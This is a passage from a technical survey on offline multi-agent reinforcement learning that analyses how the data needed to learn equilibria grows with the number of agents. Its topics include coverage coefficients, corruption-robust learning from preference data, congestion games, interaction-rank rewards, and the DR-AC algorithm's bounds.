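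### Four sources of dependence on N

The number of agents can enter a bound in four ways:

| Source | Growth with binary actions | Value for N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | Cᴺ in the running example | 1,024 for C = 2 |
| Separate estimates for each joint action | 2ᴺ | 1,024 |
| Logarithm of the size of the reward class, with 11 possible values per joint action | 2ᴺ × log 11 | 2,455 |
| One guarantee for each agent | log N for the largest gain, N for the sum of gains | 2.3 or 10 |

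The density ratio reflects a real lack of data, but the size of the reward class may matter only because of how the proof works. For ten agents, the general formula requires about 1.35 million samples for a training error of 0.02. It requires 1,024 times as many, or 1.4 billion, for the same squared error on "all play 1". An analyst who knows the target in advance needs to average only about 13 scores of that joint action, and with C = 2, a dataset of roughly 13,000 records contains that many.

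The last row depends on the definition of the gap. If the gap is the largest gain, N guarantees must hold at once, which replaces δ with δ/N and adds log N to the bound. If the gap is the sum of the agents' gains, the errors add up and the bound grows by a factor of N.

### What a strategy-wise bonus removes

Cui and Du remove the factor for separate estimates with their strategy-wise bonus, the single margin of error for a whole policy described earlier. In a one-step game, a joint action a has about M × P_data(a) records. Apart from logarithmic factors, the margins for a policy π are

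separate margins: Σ π(a) / √(M × P_data(a)) ≤ √(C_max(π) × number of joint actions / M)

single margin: √(Σ π(a)² / (M × P_data(a))) = √(C₂(π)/M)

The single margin must hold for every policy the learner might choose, which multiplies it by the square root of the logarithm of the number of distinguishable policies. This factor stays small for product policies because each agent's probabilities vary separately. The earlier count for ten agents was 26 billion product policies, and the logarithm of that number is only 24. A correlated policy for ten agents has 1,023 free probabilities, so the same argument would make the margin grow exponentially with the number of agents again.

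Suppose that every agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability, both in equilibrium and in the data. A deviation by one agent at most doubles the probability of any joint action, so the unilateral coefficient is 2 for every N. For such a deviation, the separate margins still add up to √(2ᴺ/M), while the single margin is √(2/M) before the correction for the number of policies.

For games with H steps and S situations, Cui and Du state that the gap is at most of order

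√(H⁴ × S² × (A₁ + … + A_N) × C_uni(π*) / M)

where Aᵢ is agent i's number of actions. The sum has replaced the product A₁ × … × A_N, but the unilateral coefficient remains. The formula also leaves out a factor of N that appears in the theorem behind it. Omitting it is right if the gap is the largest gain, but Cui and Du define the gap as a sum, and for that definition M must be N² times as large. The logarithmic factors that the formula hides contain the logarithm of the number of joint actions, which adds a further factor proportional to N. That factor is probably avoidable, because the two-player proof multiplies two logarithms where it could add them.

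The version of the theorem that uses the true data distribution also requires

M ≥ 8 × log(S × H × A₁ × … × A_N / δ) / p_min

where p_min is the smallest positive probability of any situation and joint action in the data. In the example with equal probabilities, this is about 81,000 records for ten agents and 141 million for twenty, although the unilateral coefficient is 2 in both cases. The algorithm really does need so many records, because it treats every unrecorded joint action as completely unknown. With 10,000 records of 20 agents, 99 per cent of the joint actions are missing. A learner that knows the behaviour policy can avoid this problem by weighting the scores by their density ratios, as in the earlier check. For a deviation chosen in advance, the standard error is then at most √(2/M), whatever N is.

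*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) cites results showing that learning a Nash equilibrium in general games can take a number of samples exponential in N. Cui and Du's bound does not contradict these results, because the assumption of good unilateral coverage already contains information about where an equilibrium lies.

A learner that can request new samples has another way to avoid estimating a reward for every joint action, at least when it aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium. It estimates the reward of each agent's own actions while the others follow their current policies, and repeats this as those policies change. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one such algorithm, Q-FTRL, needs samples in proportion to A₁ + … + A_N, whereas estimating the whole game takes samples in proportion to the product. A fixed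 dataset doesn't allow this approach because its averages reflect the policies the other agents followed when the data was collected, as in the first section's 2×2 game.

If the equilibrium is deterministic, the strategy-wise bonus has no advantage, because the equilibrium and the best deviations from it each consist of one joint action per situation and there is only one margin to count. In this case, the growth with N comes mainly from the unilateral coefficient.

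### One agent explores at a time

None of the papers discussed here contains the following calculation, which uses only the definition of the unilateral coefficient. Suppose the agents play an equilibrium π*, except that in each record one randomly chosen agent explores by picking one of its A actions with equal probability. For any agent i and joint action a,

P_data(a) ≥ (1/N) × (1/A) × π*₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ)

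because agent i is the explorer with probability 1/N and then plays aᵢ with probability 1/A. If agent i deviates to a policy μ, the joint action has probability μ(aᵢ) × π*₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ), which is at most π*₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ). The density ratio is therefore at most N × A.

If all agents instead choose independently and uniformly, a deterministic equilibrium has probability 1/Aᴺ in the data, and the coefficient is Aᴺ. For binary actions and a deterministic equilibrium, the two ways of collecting data compare as follows:

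| Agents | One agent explores | All agents play uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) also points out that, with uniform data, the coverage coefficient puts the product A₁ × … × A_N back into offline bounds. Chen and Zhang credit unilateral coverage with replacing this product by a sum, but that is true only if the coefficient stays small.

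For a deterministic equilibrium, the coefficient must grow at least linearly with the number of agents. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023) show in *Offline Congestion Games* that it is smallest when the data are spread evenly over the equilibrium and all its unilateral deviations. For N agents with A actions each, these make up N(A − 1) + 1 joint actions, or 11 for ten agents with two actions each.

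Instead of taking turns, the agents can each depart independently from a deterministic equilibrium with probability x. With two actions, the coefficient is then 1/(x(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹) for x up to one half. With ten agents and x = 0.1, it is about 26. With 100 agents and the same x, it rises to about 339,000, because almost every record contains several departures at once. Lowering x to 0.01 reduces it to about 270. The probability of departure should therefore fall roughly as 1/N.

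Collecting such data requires the agents to already be near an equilibrium. This may be realistic for a system that has settled down and whose operators test changes on one agent at a time.

Agents' private information can also change the equilibrium that the data must cover. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) proves that this can change the coefficient by an amount that grows with the number of private types. For a fixed reference policy, the coefficient stays the same.

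### Corrupted human feedback

More data cannot repair every gap in coverage if someone tampers with the records. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies records that compare trajectories and have N preference labels, one per agent. An attacker sees the whole dataset, then may change the trajectories and labels in at most a fraction q of the records. This corruption level q must be below one half.

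Rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of the situation and joint action. The algorithm fits each agent's reward with a trimmed form of maximum likelihood, which leaves out records that fit badly, and then minimises an estimate of the gap. Under uniform coverage, the gap is at most of order

N × q^(1−o(1)) + N/√M

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero, so the first term is nearly proportional to q. The second term vanishes as M grows, but the first does not. The factor N arises because the gap is again a sum over agents. Averaged over the agents, the limit hardly depends on N.

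This linear growth assumes that d and the data's coverage stay fixed. The full bound contains 1/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data cover the least covered direction in feature space. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, the ξ for transitions is at most 1/d. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so if each joint action has its own feature, d is at least 1,024 and so is 1/ξ. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with H.

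The running example shows why exponential growth can return. In a one-step game with ten agents and C = 2, about 0.195 per cent of comparisons include "all play 1". An attacker with q = 0.002 can rewrite all of those comparisons, however large M is.

Under unilateral coverage, Nika and colleagues prove a limit of order

N × √q + N/√M

plus an optimisation error. For ten agents and q = 0.01, the corruption term rises from roughly 0.1 to 1, ignoring the other factors. Halving it requires q to fall by a factor of four. The known lower limits apply to uniform coverage, so it remains open whether the square root is necessary here.

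Both algorithms search over all product policies and are impractical for large games. A third algorithm targets a coarse correlated equilibrium instead and runs in quasi-polynomial time. It adds an error of order H × N²/T after T rounds of optimisation, so running more rounds can reduce this error without more data.

### Congestion games and what the log records

In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of facilities, such as the roads on a route, and each facility's reward depends on how many agents use it. The number of actions per agent can grow exponentially with the number of facilities. With F facilities, an agent can have up to 2ᶠ actions, so ten roads allow up to 1,024 actions. Every congestion game has a deterministic equilibrium, so the unilateral coefficient is at least the number of actions of any one agent.

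Jiang, Cui and colleagues show that the data do not have to cover all these actions if the log records the reward of each facility. A deviation by one agent changes the number of users of any facility by at most one, so the data only have to contain, for each facility, its number of users in equilibrium and the numbers one higher and one lower that a deviation could produce. With well-chosen data, the coefficient for facilities is at most 3, whatever N and F are. The gap is then at most of order F × √(N/M), apart from logarithmic factors, so the M needed to keep the gap fixed grows only linearly with the number of agents. The condition is close to necessary, since leaving out one of these numbers for one facility can make learning impossible.

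The same data may be useless if the log records only each agent's total reward. Consider two agents and two facilities with these rewards per user:

| | First facility, one user | First facility, two users | Second facility, one user | Second facility, two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Game B | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

In a third of the data, both agents choose both facilities. In the rest, one agent chooses both and the other chooses none. In both games, an agent that uses the facilities alone gets a reward of 2, and agents that share them get −0.5 each. We therefore can't tell the games apart from the data, even though the data include each facility with one user and with two. Both agents should use the first facility in game A, but this is not an equilibrium in game B.

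The paper concludes that the gap is at least 1/8 in one of the games, but this bound is too high for policies that randomise. If each agent independently uses the first facility 87 per cent of the time, and only one of them uses the second, the gap is below 0.08 in both games. The impossibility result still holds, because no policy is an equilibrium in both games.

Jiang and colleagues learn from each agent's total reward by treating the reward as linear, with one feature for each combination of facility and number of users. The data must then cover the feature directions of every unilateral deviation. Recording the equilibrium and every case in which one agent adds or drops one facility is enough, because the effects of larger changes are sums of these. With ten agents and ten facilities, that takes 101 joint actions instead of 10,231. The number of records in their bound grows as N³ × F⁶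 for N agents and F facilities, which is polynomial but already a billion with ten of each, before constants.

If the log contains only the combined reward of all agents, data that meet this condition can still be insufficient, so the paper requires a stronger form of it. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures* (2026) similarly compares detailed and aggregate feedback in games where agents form groups and care who else is in theirs.

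## Interaction rank: when each reward term involves few agents

The factor Cᴺ comes from errors confined to a single joint action. Suppose every candidate reward is a sum of terms, each involving only a few agents. Two such rewards cannot differ on just one joint action, because changing a term changes the reward of every joint action in which those few agents make the same choices. The bound then depends on how well the data cover the actions of small groups of agents.

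### Definition and examples

Let x stand for the situation together with agent i's own action. As Zhan and colleagues define it, agent i's reward has interaction rank K if

r(x, a) = g₀(x) + Σ gⱼ(x, aⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(x, aⱼ, aₖ) + …

where the sums run over the other agents and no term involves more than K − 1 of them. The functions g can have any shape. Every reward has rank at most N, so the definition restricts the reward only if K is smaller than N. This notion of rank is unrelated to the number of features in a low-rank model.

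With K = 1, an agent's reward depends only on the situation and its own action. With K = 2, it is a sum of pairwise interactions. Games in which every agent has such a reward are called polymatrix games, or separable network games, as *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025) notes. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example with three players. One chooses to relax or defend, and the other two choose to attack it or each other. If the first player relaxes, it loses a fixed amount for each attacker, so its reward is a sum of two pairwise terms. If it lost something only when both attacked, its reward would have rank 3.

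In a network game, an agent's reward depends on its own action and those of its neighbours. With d neighbours, the rank is at most d + 1, however many agents the network contains. Zhan and colleagues equate K with the degree of the network, which fits their definition only if each agent counts as its own neighbour.

In a congestion game, the rank depends on how a road's reward changes with the number of users. A reward that falls linearly with this number has rank 2. If the reward depends on the square of the number, the rank is 3, because squaring a sum of other agents' actions produces products of two agents' actions.

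Zhan and colleagues also note that a reward that is a smooth function of continuous actions can be approximated by a Taylor expansion. In an expansion to order m around a reference point, no term involves more than m other agents, so the expansion's rank is at most m + 1. The approximation is accurate near the reference point, but a change in policy may move the agents' actions away from it.

### A reward with no low-rank form

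Suppose three agents receive 1 if they all play 1, and 0 otherwise. When agent 1 plays 1, its rewards satisfy

r(1,1,1) − r(1,1,0) − r(1,0,1) + r(1,0,0) = 1

This expression is zero for any pairwise reward because each term depends on at most one of the other two agents, so every value it takes appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The reward therefore has rank 3. A reward given only when all N agents play 1 has rank N, by the same alternating sum over the actions of the N − 1 other agents.

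### The theorem

Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that both r* and r̂ have interaction rank K. Given x, the other agents must act independently of one another, both in the data and on the target. The density ratio must be at most C for x, and at most C for each other agent's action given x. With W = N − 1 other agents, the theorem then gives

E_target[(r̂ − r*)²] ≲ (2W)^(2(K−1)) × C^K × ε

where ≲ hides a constant factor. For unrestricted rewards the factor is Cᴺ. The number of agents has moved from the exponent to the base, and only K remains in the exponent.

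The factor C^K is unavoidable. Suppose r̂ is wrong only when agent i and K − 1 particular others all play 1. In the running example, that happens in a fraction 1/C^K of the data and always on the target, so the squared error is exactly C^K times larger on the target than on the data.

The theorem also bounds the class-relative coefficient C_sq(R) from the section on concentrability. Zhan and colleagues use it to show that the similar coefficient of Zhang, Bai and Jiang can be small, but they write the bound as C^K, leaving out the factor that depends on N.

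### The proof for pairwise rewards

Let e = r̂ − r* and K = 2. The difference between two pairwise rewards is also pairwise, so

e(x, a) = e₀(x) + Σ eⱼ(x, aⱼ)

The proof bounds each of these N terms on the data, moves each to the target separately, and adds them up.

We centre each eⱼ by subtracting its average on the data given x, and add that average to e₀. This leaves the sum unchanged and makes E_data[eⱼ | x] = 0 for every j.

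Without this step, a small ε would not limit the separate terms. Adding 5 to e₂ and subtracting 5 from e₃ leaves e unchanged, so r̂ could equal r* exactly while two of its terms were off by 5. Centring removes this freedom, because each centred term is determined by e:

eⱼ(x, aⱼ) = E_data[e | x, aⱼ] − E_data[e | x]

**Splitting the training error.** Squaring e produces products of different terms. Since the other agents act independently in the data given x,

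E_data[eⱼ × eₖ | x] = E_data[eⱼ | x] × E_data[eₖ | x] = 0

The products of e₀ with the other terms also average to zero. The terms are therefore orthogonal, and the training error is the sum of their mean squares:

ε = E_data[e₀²] + Σ E_data[eⱼ²]

The term e₀ depends only on x, so its mean square grows by at most a factor of C on the target distribution. Each eⱼ depends only on x and one other action, so its mean square grows by at most a factor of C².

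**Adding the terms.** The square of a sum of N numbers is at most N times the sum of their squares. Therefore

E_target[e²] ≤ N × (C × E_data[e₀²] + C² × Σ E_data[eⱼ²]) ≤ N × C² × ε

This factor, (W + 1) × C², is smaller than the published one. The orthogonality of centred terms is a classical result, which *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work. Zhan and colleagues do not use it to split ε among the terms. They draw agent j's action twice, compare the two average errors, and conclude that the mean square of each eⱼ is at most 2ε. Their proof allows every term an error of 2ε at once, although orthogonality limits the total across terms to ε.

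The proof requires the agents' actions to be independent only in the data. For the target distribution, it uses only the density ratios of x and of each pair (x, aⱼ), so the actions may be correlated, as they can be in a coarse correlated equilibrium.

For general K, the same argument gives the factor B × C^K, where B is the number of ways to choose at most K − 1 of the other agents.

### The factors in numbers

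For C = 2 and pairwise rewards, the factors are:

| Agents | Any reward, 2ᴺ | Published factor, constants ignored | Factor from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,296 | 40 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5,776 | 80 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 38,416 | 200 |

With ten agents, the published factor is no better than the general one, partly because of rounding in the proof. Keeping the exact constants in Zhan and colleagues' steps gives 740 instead of 1,296.

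The difference is larger for K = 3. With 20 agents, the published factor is about 16.7 million, 16 times the general factor, while the factor derived from orthogonality is 1,528. The better bound shows that three-way interactions are not hopeless for 20 agents, although the published formula, taken literally, implies that they are.

The running example with C = 2 shows that the factor must grow linearly with N. Suppose r̂ is exact when agent i plays 0. When it plays 1, let e₀ be t, and let each eⱼ be t if agent j plays 1 and −t if it plays 0. In the data the terms partly cancel, and ε = N × t²/2. On the target they all have the same sign, so the squared error is N² × t², or 2N × ε. The factor from orthogonality, 4N, is therefore at most twice the best possible.

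With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee for unrestricted rewards gives no useful limit on the error for 14 or more agents. The guarantee for pairwise rewards limits the target's squared error to 0.008 with 20 agents and 0.02 with 50.

Low interaction rank also makes ε easier to reduce, because a pairwise reward for ten agents with binary actions has 20 free parameters instead of 1,024. If each parameter has 11 possible values, the general formula requires about 1.1 million samples for a squared error of 0.02 on "all play 1", compared with 1.4 billion for unrestricted rewards.

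### When the agents' actions are correlated in the data

Suppose agents 2 and 3 each play 1 half the time, but choose the same action in 99 per cent of the records. Suppose also that agent 1's learned reward is too high by t whenever agent 2 plays 1, and too low by t whenever agent 3 plays 1. The two errors cancel when agents 2 and 3 choose the same action, so ε is 0.01 × t². If agent 2 plays 1 and agent 3 plays 0 on the target, the squared error is t², which is 100 times ε. With three agents and C = 2, the bound would have limited this factor to 12.

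None of the density ratios in the theorem reflects this problem, because each agent still plays both actions equally often. If agent 2 instead copied agent 1 in 99 per cent of the records, C would rise to 100, because the theorem uses the probability of agent 2's action given agent 1's action.

Correlation can come from a signal that all agents see, such as a traffic light. If the log records the signal, the signal is part of x, and the theorem requires independence only given x. MacQueen and Wright point out that learning agents can also become correlated through their shared history of play.

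Pooling records from several stages of training correlates the actions too, even if the agents act independently within each stage. This is harmless if every stage covers the target well, because the theorem then holds for each stage separately and averaging over the stages gives the same bound for the pooled data. In the example with 99 per cent agreement, the log could mix a stage in which both agents nearly always play 1 with a stage in which both nearly always play 0, and neither stage covers the target well.

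A weaker guarantee holds if the data are not too far from independent. Suppose every joint action is at least m times as likely in the data as under some distribution Q in which the agents act independently. The mean squared error under Q is then at most ε/m, and applying the theorem with Q as the data distribution bounds the error under the target, with an extra factor of 1/m. In the example, m is 0.02, so the factor rises from 12 to 600. If a game contained ten such pairs of agents, m would be 0.02¹⁰, and the factor would again grow exponentially with the number of agents.

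Statisticians have studied the same decomposition for functions with dependent inputs. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves that it is unique if, however the inputs are split into two groups, the joint density is at least a fixed fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. Ferrere and colleagues consider continuous inputs in a bounded box whose joint density lies between two positive constants. Each term is then orthogonal to every function of fewer of its own variables, but terms for different agents need not be orthogonal to each other. Their main theorem expresses the terms in a Riesz basis, a set of functions for which the mean square of any weighted sum is between A and B times the sum of its squared coefficients. The mean squares of the terms then add up to at most (B/A) × ε, so the transfer bound holds with an extra factor of B/A.

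A unique decomposition does not guarantee a useful bound. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) replaces independence with two weaker conditions, one of which is that no group of inputs may determine another. Two agents that agree 99 per cent of the time meet this condition, yet the error grows a hundredfold.

Additive models, which sum arbitrary functions of separate features, have a more practical test. Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove that these models can extrapolate to new distributions if the features' covariance matrix is well-conditioned, meaning no direction has very little variance. They describe their assumptions as stylized.

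With binary actions, the idea gives an explicit bound. Once x is fixed, a pairwise reward is linear in the other agents' actions. If each of those actions is equally common and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, the error at any joint action with that x is at most

(1 + W/(4λ)) × ε

where ε is now the training error given x. For independent agents λ is ¼, and the factor is N. For the two agents that nearly always agree, λ is 0.005, and the factor is 101. An analyst can estimate this matrix from the log without knowing the rewards, and it has only W² entries, whereas there are 2ᴺ joint actions.

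### When the reward is only approximately of rank K

Real rewards may have a small remainder that no sum of low-order terms captures. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study regression when the best function in the class is off by at most η at every point. Even with unlimited data, least squares can have a squared error of nearly C_max × η² on the target, although the best function's squared error is at most η². They call this misspecification amplification.

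For example, suppose there are ten agents, C = 2, and the class contains two functions. The first is off by 0.01 on every joint action, and the second is exact except on "all play 1", where it is off by slightly less than 0.32. That joint action makes up only 1/1,024 of the data, so the second function has the lower training error and least squares selects it. Its squared error on the target is about 0.1, compared with 0.0001 for the first, and more data cannot help.

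These two functions cannot both be pairwise, because their difference is a constant except on one joint action. Low interaction rank therefore limits the amplification too. Let r̄ be a pairwise function within η of r* everywhere, and let r̂ be the pairwise function that least squares selects with unlimited data. On the data, the root-mean-square distance of each from r* is at most η, so they are at most 2η apart. Their difference is pairwise, so the transfer bound applies to it, and

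E_target[(r̂ − r*)²] ≤ (2C√N + 1)² × η²

For 20 agents, C = 2 and η = 0.01, this is 0.036. For unrestricted rewards, the factor C_max × η² would be about 105, far above the largest possible error of 1.

Amortila and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the amplification for any finite class. It compares each candidate f with every other candidate g, but only on records where their predictions differ by at least a set threshold, which must be 3η or more. It chooses the f whose squared loss exceeds its strongest rival's by the least. In the example, the function that is off by 0.32 can no longer offset that error by being slightly better everywhere else, because the method ignores those small differences. Comparing all pairs of candidates is slow for a large class, and the number of samples needed still grows in proportion to the density ratio.

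All of this requires the remainder to be small at every joint action, not just on average. Suppose ten agents receive a reward of 1 only when they all play 1, and the data are uniform. The best pairwise fit has a training error of 0.001, but it predicts a reward of about 0.02 for "all play 1", where the true reward is 1. Amortila and colleagues show that when only the average misspecification is small, no method that must choose a function from the class can avoid the amplification in general.

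This limits what the available evidence for low interaction rank can show. Ferrere and colleagues find that terms with one or two variables often explain most of the variance in the output of models trained on tabular data. But variance is an average over the data, and their inputs were not the actions of agents in a game. MacQueen and Wright's experiments with Leduc poker, a small version of poker, are more relevant. Their results suggest that self-play, in which an algorithm trains against copies of itself, leads to a part of the game that a sum of two-player games approximates well. The approximation may be worse for strategies that self-play does not reach.

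### When K is unknown

Zhan and colleagues recommend the smallest K that can represent the true reward r*. With a lower K, the class does not contain r*. This happened in the earlier attempt to fit the 2×2 game with agent 1's action alone, which used a rank-1 model for a rank-2 reward. With a higher K, the guarantee is valid but weaker, because each additional unit of K multiplies the bound by C and by a further factor that grows with N.

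People usually choose a model by comparing prediction errors on held-out records, which come from the data distribution. Wang and colleagues calculate how this can hide errors that grow when the distribution changes. Suppose a model omits a term that adds c to the reward when agents 1 and 2 both play 1, and in the data each does so independently with probability p. The omission adds c²p² to the error on the data. If agent 1 switches to always playing 1, the omission adds c²p, which is 1/p times as much. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the omission adds 0.0009 to the error on the data, 0.009 after agent 1 switches, and 0.09 if both agents always play 1. A comparison on held-out data could easily favour the model without the term.

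Their method, Selective Interaction-Rank Validation (SIRV), compares the models on distributions that matter for equilibria:

1. On one half of the log, fit a reward model for each K and compute an equilibrium of each.
2. Mix each equilibrium with the behaviour policy, and list the distributions that result from these mixtures and from every deviation by one agent.
3. On the other half, compute an upper limit on each model's squared error for every distribution in the list, including those that came from other models.
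4. Choose the smallest K whose worst upper limit is within a set tolerance of the best.

The method requires known action probabilities in the log. It returns no answer if a listed distribution contains joint actions that the behaviour policy never plays, or if the error limits are too wide.

Wang and colleagues tested SIRV on 2,048 random three-player games for each type of game. When the log could contain every joint action, SIRV gave an answer in 91.7 per cent of runs. In the other runs, they used the K with the lowest held-out error. For games of rank 1 or 2, the equilibrium gaps were the same as when they always chose K by held-out error. For rank 3, SIRV lowered the average gap by 0.005, in games whose payoffs lay between 0.22 and 0.78.

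In a harder test, the true rank was 3 but the method could choose only K = 1 or 2. With noise that varied between joint actions, SIRV lowered the average gap by 0.014. It did better than held-out error in 49 per cent of the games and worse in 26 per cent. A simpler version, which used point estimates of the errors on the same distributions and always gave an answer, lowered the average gap by 0.017. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing on the right distributions, while the upper limits provide a guarantee without improving the average choice.

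In tests with three, five and eight agents, SIRV improved the average gap, but it answered less often and its guarantees weakened as the number of agents grew. In three of the nine combinations of agent number and data coverage, it did not meet the paper's criterion even with 1.28 million samples. SIRV probably does worse with more agents because it estimates the error separately for each joint action, so it needs records of all the joint actions that matter.

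A test of whether the reward has low rank cannot reduce the data it needs by assuming low rank. If a log contains no example of "all play 1", as can easily happen with 20 agents, no test on that log can distinguish a pairwise reward from the same reward plus a bonus for that joint action. A small K then has to be justified by knowledge of how the rewards arise, such as a map showing which drivers can share a road.

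## Learning an equilibrium from rewards of low interaction rank

If r̂ is accurate on many joint policies, a learner can look for an equilibrium of the learned rewards instead of the true ones. Cui and Du's method may have to check every candidate joint policy to find an equilibrium. Zhan and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this search, and they use low interaction rank to prove that the algorithm's output is close to an equilibrium under the true rewards.

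### The algorithm

The simplest setting is a contextual game, in which the agents see a public context, act once at the same time, and each receive their own reward. In the data, agent i follows a behaviour policy νᵢ, and the agents act independently given the context. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each agent, fit a reward model of interaction rank K to the recorded scores by least squares.
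2. Start every agent at its behaviour policy. In each round t, compute r̂ᵢᵗ(a), the average learned reward of agent i's action a when the others follow their current policies.
3. Give agent i the new policy p that maximises Σ p(a) × r̂ᵢᵗ(a) − λ × χ²(p, νᵢ) − (1/η) × Σ (p(a) − πᵢᵗ(a))² / νᵢ(a).
4. After T rounds, return a mixture that picks one round at random and has all agents play their policies from that round.

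The first penalty keeps each policy close to the data. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare actions more strongly than KL does. The second penalty keeps each policy close to the previous one, so that the agents do not overreact to each other's changes.

Each update involves only one agent's action probabilities, so the computation does not grow exponentially with N. Low rank also reduces the computation needed for the averaging in step 2. With ten agents, binary actions and pairwise rewards, the average for one action is a constant plus 18 weighted terms, whereas a general reward requires a sum over 512 combinations. The agents need each other's current policies during training and a shared random number to pick the round, although the paper calls the method decentralised.

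Suppose two agents each have one action worth 0.5 more than the alternative, whatever the other agent does. The data are uniform, the learned rewards are exact, and λ = η = 0.1. The first update raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.506, and it reaches 1 after 162 updates. The mixture of the first 100 rounds has an equilibrium gap of 0.14 because it includes the early policies. With 1,000 rounds, the gap is 0.015. If the better action made up only 1 per cent of the data, its probability would never exceed 3.5 per cent, and the gap would stay near 0.48.

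### Three sources of error

Write V̂ᵢ for agent i's expected learned reward. If agent i deviates to a policy μ in round t, its true gain splits into three parts:

Vᵢ(μ, π₋ᵢᵗ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) = [Vᵢ(μ, π₋ᵢᵗ) − V̂ᵢ(μ, π₋ᵢᵗ)] + [V̂ᵢ(πᵗ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ)] + [V̂ᵢ(μ, π₋ᵢᵗ) − V̂ᵢ(πᵗ)]

The first bracket is the amount by which r̂ underestimates the deviation. For pairwise rewards, the error is a sum of terms that each involve agent i and at most one other agent j. The chi-squared transfer therefore multiplies the mean squared error of a term by at most

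(1 + χ²(μ, νᵢ)) × (1 + χ²(πⱼᵗ, νⱼ))

averaged over contexts. For a general reward, this product would have N factors. The penalty towards the data limits the second factor, and the first is small if the data cover the deviation well.

The second bracket is the amount by which r̂ overestimates the reward of the current joint policy. Here agent i's own policy may also have moved away from the data. As in the single-agent case, the penalty offsets the error this movement can cause, because the penalty grows faster than the error.

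The third bracket is the gain that the learned rewards predict. The updates are a no-regret method, which means that the average predicted gain from any fixed deviation shrinks over time, however the other agents change their policies. If χ²(μ, νᵢ) is at most C, this average is at most

λC + C/(ηT) + η/4

The proof then averages all three bracketed terms over the T rounds. This average applies to the mixture as a single joint policy because a deviating agent has to commit before the random draw. The mixture is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, although the policies of a single round may be far from any equilibrium.

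### Covered and uncovered deviations

For suitable λ, η and T, Zhan and colleagues obtain the following bound for contextual games, up to a constant factor:

gap(π̂) ≲ max over i, min over C ≥ 1 of [C × ((2N²)^(K−1) × ε)^(1/(3K−1)) + suboptᵢ(C)]

The term suboptᵢ(C) is how much more agent i could gain from an unrestricted deviation than from one whose chi-squared divergence from νᵢ is at most C. A larger C covers more deviations but multiplies the statistical error. The algorithm does not need the best C as an input, because the bound holds for every C at once.

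For example, suppose one of an agent's two actions has probability 0.001 in the data. Deviations with C = 1 play this rare action at most 3.3 per cent of the time, and deviations with C = 10 play it at most 10 per cent of the time. C must be at least 999 to cover a policy that always plays it. If the rare action is worse than the common one, C = 1 covers the best deviation and suboptᵢ is zero. If the rare action is better by 0.3, suboptᵢ is 0.29 for C = 1 and 0.27 for C = 10. The learner cannot determine which case applies, so it cannot compute the bound from the data.

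This uncertainty disappears if the data cover everything each agent could do on its own. Let C_sin be the largest ratio of an action's probability under any policy of a single agent to its probability under that agent's behaviour policy. For uniform data with binary actions, C_sin is 2 for any N. Setting C = C_sin then makes suboptᵢ zero for every agent.

### Games with several steps

The second theorem covers Markov games, in which the agents act over H steps. Each agent has a local state that changes over these steps and may depend only on the public context and the agent's own earlier states and actions, but its reward may depend on everyone's states and actions. The algorithm, DR-AC, also fits a model of each agent's transitions by maximum likelihood. Its updates replace the average learned reward with a learned Q-value, averaged over the other agents' current behaviour.

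For K = 2 the bound is

gap(π̂) ≲ max over i, min over C ≥ 1 of [C × (2N² × C_S² × H¹⁴ × log(NH|R||P|/δ) / M)^(1/8) + suboptᵢ(C)]

where M is the number of samples for each step, and |R| and |P| are the numbers of candidate reward and transition models. The coefficient C_S limits how much more often any single-agent policy can reach a local state than the data do. The proof has five terms instead of three, because the learned transitions can be wrong both for the deviation and for the current policy. Since the agents' states do not influence each other, these errors add up over the agents instead of multiplying.

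If C_sin is finite, solving for M gives

M of order N² × C_sin⁸ × C_S² × H¹⁴ / gap⁸

times the logarithm. Halving the gap therefore takes 256 times as much data, doubling the number of agents takes four times as much, and doubling the number of steps takes 16,384 times as much. The logarithm depends on N too. A pairwise reward with binary actions has 2N free parameters, so log|R| is proportional to N and the total grows roughly as N³.

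The paper's summary table lists the dependence on coverage as C^K, which would be C² here, but the theorem contains the much larger factor C_sin⁸ × C_S².

### Why the rate is so slow

This weakness comes mostly from the proof. Zhan and colleagues show that one update in a contextual game can raise a policy's chi-squared divergence from the data by at most 1/λ, so they bound the divergence after T rounds by T/λ. Because this bound grows with T, they have to stop after 1/λ² rounds. That is 100 rounds in the example with two agents, even though running longer reduced the gap.

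The update rule implies a tighter limit. Both penalties are quadratic, and comparing the new policy's score with that of νᵢ gives

(1 + 2λη) × χ²(πᵢᵗ⁺¹, νᵢ) ≤ χ²(πᵢᵗ, νᵢ) + η

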